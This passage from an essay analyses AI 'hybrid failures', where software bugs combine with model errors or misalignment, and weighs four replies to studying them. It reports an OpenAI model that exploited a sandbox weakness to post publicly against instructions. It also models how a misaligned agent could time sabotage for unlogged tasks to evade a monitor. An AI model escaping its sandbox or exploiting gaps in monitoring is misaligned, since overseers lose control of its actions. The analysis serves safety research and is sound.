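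In DeepMind's power-grid example, the agent's unsafe command sends more current through a line that needs maintenance. The agent might give this command because the maintenance database is out of date, a connector returned an empty list marked as a success, or the agent ignored a correct warning. The first two are software or data faults, and the third is a model error. An analyst would probably also find that nothing independently limits the current, so any of the three could burn out the line. The word "mistake" covers all these faults, including the missing limit, but doesn't prompt analysts to look for each one.

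Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, applied Leveson's lessons to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that engineers can't remove AI's hazards by redesigning the model alone, because the hazards also come from the people and institutions around it. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), computer scientist Deborah Raji and three colleagues argue that in public debates about AI policy, people often assume that AI products work and worry about what working products will do. They list ways in which products fail, including missing safety features and unanticipated interactions after release.

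Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends on context that a model often lacks. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, because the dangerous part may be a link that someone adds later. They conclude that the main defences against misuse must be outside the model. Their argument is about misuse, but it partly applies to bugs. A command to delete a storage volume is harmless if the volume holds only test data, but no one can tell from the command alone what the volume holds.

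However, in the experiments, two versions of GPT-5.6 responded very differently to the same false booking confirmation, so much of the difference in safety came from the models. Some models clearly make a faulty system safer, though a model can't guarantee safety by itself.

Long (2026), who was trained in these methods, raises a more recent objection in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long explains that a safety engineer begins by drawing a boundary around the system and stating the conditions in which it will operate. If the boundary is too small, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too large, the designer becomes responsible for things outside their control. Long doubts that these steps work for highly capable AI. The difficulty already arises with current coding agents, which can write new programs, find old tokens and call services their designers have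 never heard of, so an agent's boundary depends partly on what it does.

If no one can list everything a general-purpose agent might do, there is good reason to doubt that anyone could fully certify it. This is a weaker objection to using the method on particular parts of a product, because an engineer can still ask what happens when a calendar connector returns an old entry.

### Four replies

One reply is that security and reliability teams already deal with these bugs, which is largely true. Ordinary engineers fixed the faults at Asana, Railway and Anthropic, usually within days of finding them, and NIST, NSA and CISA base their advice on existing cybersecurity practice. Excess permissions in particular are a well-known problem with established solutions.

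The teams that fix bugs often don't measure how those bugs affect a model's behavior. Anthropic's software tests missed its caching bug, and its model evaluations missed the serving bugs of 2025. In each case, one group had checked the software and another had checked the model, but the failure appeared only when the two ran together under unusual conditions. AISI did examine both sides of its own July 2026 incident, investigating it once as a problem with its test environment and again as a problem with the models' alignment, but it did so after the incident had happened.

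The second reply is that hybrid failures have a smaller worst case than misalignment or misuse. DeepMind's researchers rely on this argument when they set mistakes aside, and no documented hybrid failure comes close to the harm they have in mind. A misaligned agent or a criminal might also wait until nobody is watching, or adapt when engineers block it, which a bug doesn't do because it has no aims.

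The argument has two weaknesses. First, its comparison with human mistakes assumes that AI mistakes are equally independent, but thousands of agents can share one model and one faulty connector. This makes severe harm from mistakes somewhat more likely than the DeepMind researchers suggest, though not necessarily as likely as severe harm from misalignment, because the conditions for a catastrophe are still hard to meet. Second, the argument treats bugs and misalignment as competing concerns. If the model's part in a hybrid failure is misalignment, the worst case is as bad as for misalignment alone, and the bug may be what makes it possible. The argument is therefore strong for a bug combined with an honest mistake, but weak for a bug combined with a model that is trying to get around its limits.

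The third reply is that better engineering will fix these failures, so they need no special attention from safety researchers. Many do have simple fixes, such as idempotency keys to prevent duplicated actions. Companies also have commercial reasons to stop their products from deleting customers' data.

Those reasons are weaker when the harm falls on strangers, as it did when models under test broke into other companies' systems. An unfixed bug can also become more dangerous as models improve. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that a weakness in one of its sandboxes was not new, and that earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. One of OpenAI's internal models later spent about an hour finding a sandbox weakness so it could post its results publicly on GitHub, despite an explicit instruction to post only to Slack. A more capable and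 persistent model turned an old fault into an incident, so developers may now need to fix faults they could safely have left alone last year.

This reply also gives a reason to work on the problem, because if the problem is easy to fix, each hour of work on it achieves more. It supports leaving the work to others only if they are actually doing it.

The last reply is that frontier risk analyses are selective on purpose. Anthropic states that it wants its policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and Bengio and colleagues narrowed their 2026 report to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities. A document that covered every harmful bug would be useless for deciding whether to release a model. It would also be unfair to criticise *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) for discussing only the two risks in its title, since its subject is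 the tension between them.

This justifies leaving out lost car bookings and mistaken meeting times, but not a whole kind of cause. OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths and economic damage, so a power cut that kills 60 people is equally severe whether a terrorist, a scheming model or an outdated maintenance record caused it. If the analysts have considered the outdated record and found it too unlikely, they could explain why in a paragraph, as DeepMind's researchers did, but most of the frameworks contain no such explanation.

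### Unnamed, under-analysed or short of effort

The claim that hybrid failures are unnamed is mostly wrong if it means accidents in general. Risk analyses call these "mistakes", "malfunctions" or "control incidents", and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, makes accidents in AI organisations one of its four main categories. The claim is closer to the truth for the combination itself, since none of the documents in the table has a term for harm that needs both a bug and a model's bad decision. DeepMind's Shah and colleagues mention mixtures of their categories, but the mixture they describe in detail is a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person.

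The evidence better supports the claim that people under-analyse hybrid failures. The documents that shape policy and company decisions contain almost no scenarios in which a tool, cache or permission fails, and no thresholds for such faults. This began to change in the summer of 2026. IST, a security and technology think tank, assessed that summer's incidents as warnings of loss of control, and found that all of them involved disabled safety filters, no live monitoring and some route to the internet. It also asked to see the test prompts, to separate the models' behaviour from badly specified limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists sandboxing and systems safety among the needs for safer agents. Researchers outside these institutions published many fault-injection studies in 2026, but this growing literature has hardly reached the documents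 used to decide when a model is safe to release.

Neither of these claims establishes that hybrid failures deserve more effort. A small topic may be small for good reason. A rough estimate of what extra work is worth is

value of extra work = chance of the harm × size of the harm × share of it that the work removes

Suppose hybrid failures will cost $50 million over the next year, and one project would prevent 5% of that loss. That project is worth $2.5 million. Suppose a second project would remove 0.1% of the risk of a misalignment disaster that would cost $100 billion. If the chance of the disaster is 1%, the second project is worth $1 million, less than the first. If the chance is 5%, it is worth $5 million, more than the first. These figures are invented, but real estimates of the chance of disaster differ by much more than a factor of five, and there is no published count of hybrid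 failures from which to estimate their cost.

The argument for more effort is stronger where the same work reduces the risks from both hybrid failures and misalignment. Checking that a test environment is offline protects outsiders whether the model is confused or misaligned. Narrowly scoped access tokens, delayed deletion and complete logs also help in both cases. By contrast, marking old calendar entries as stale does little about misalignment, and the companies that sell calendar assistants benefit most from it. Safety researchers could therefore reasonably add software faults to the tests they already run and leave most other bugs to product teams. A separate field for hybrid failures would be harder to justify on present evidence.

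### Adding a bug to a misalignment analysis

Analyses of misalignment usually argue that a model is unlikely to attempt sabotage and that monitoring would catch an attempt. If a company's coding agents attempt something harmful in 100 of every million tasks and a monitor catches 99% of the attempts, one attempt per million tasks goes undetected.

Now suppose that a logging bug drops the records of 2% of tasks, so that the monitor never receives them. If the attempts are spread evenly, the number that go undetected is

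100 × (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 3

The bug has tripled the risk, even though the monitor is as accurate as before on everything it receives.

| Situation | Undetected attempts per million tasks |
|---|---|
| Monitor catches 99%, no logging bug | 1 |
| Monitor catches 99%, with the bug | 3.0 |
| Monitor catches 99.9%, with the bug | 2.1 |
| Monitor catches 99%, and every attempt falls in an unlogged task | 100 |

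Making the monitor ten times less likely to miss an attempt removes less than half of the extra risk, while repairing the log removes all of it. The last row is the reason to study the bug and the misalignment together. A misaligned agent that could tell which tasks went unlogged might save its attempts for them, which a merely mistaken agent can't do. Assessing the two problems separately and adding the results would miss this effect. These numbers are also invented, and the 100 is based on the assumption that the agent can recognise unlogged tasks and makes as many attempts as before.

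A bug can also undermine evidence that a model is safe. Suppose researchers test whether a model will disable its monitoring. If a parsing bug drops the model's tool call, they may record good behaviour even though the model tried to disable the monitoring. They can check for this by including a few harmless tasks that require the same tool. If those calls are missing too, the researchers can't infer the model's intentions from the test.

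In at least one case, a bug produced the bad disposition itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a small model to write text that people rated highly. A code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured whatever people rated lowest. The raters had instructions to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished.

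That model could do harm only through the text it wrote. A similar error in training an agent with tools might be harder to notice, especially if the agent misbehaved on only some tasks. As a test, a company that trains such agents could reverse the reward on a small share of tasks in a contained copy, then check whether its alignment evaluations detect the change before the training run ends.
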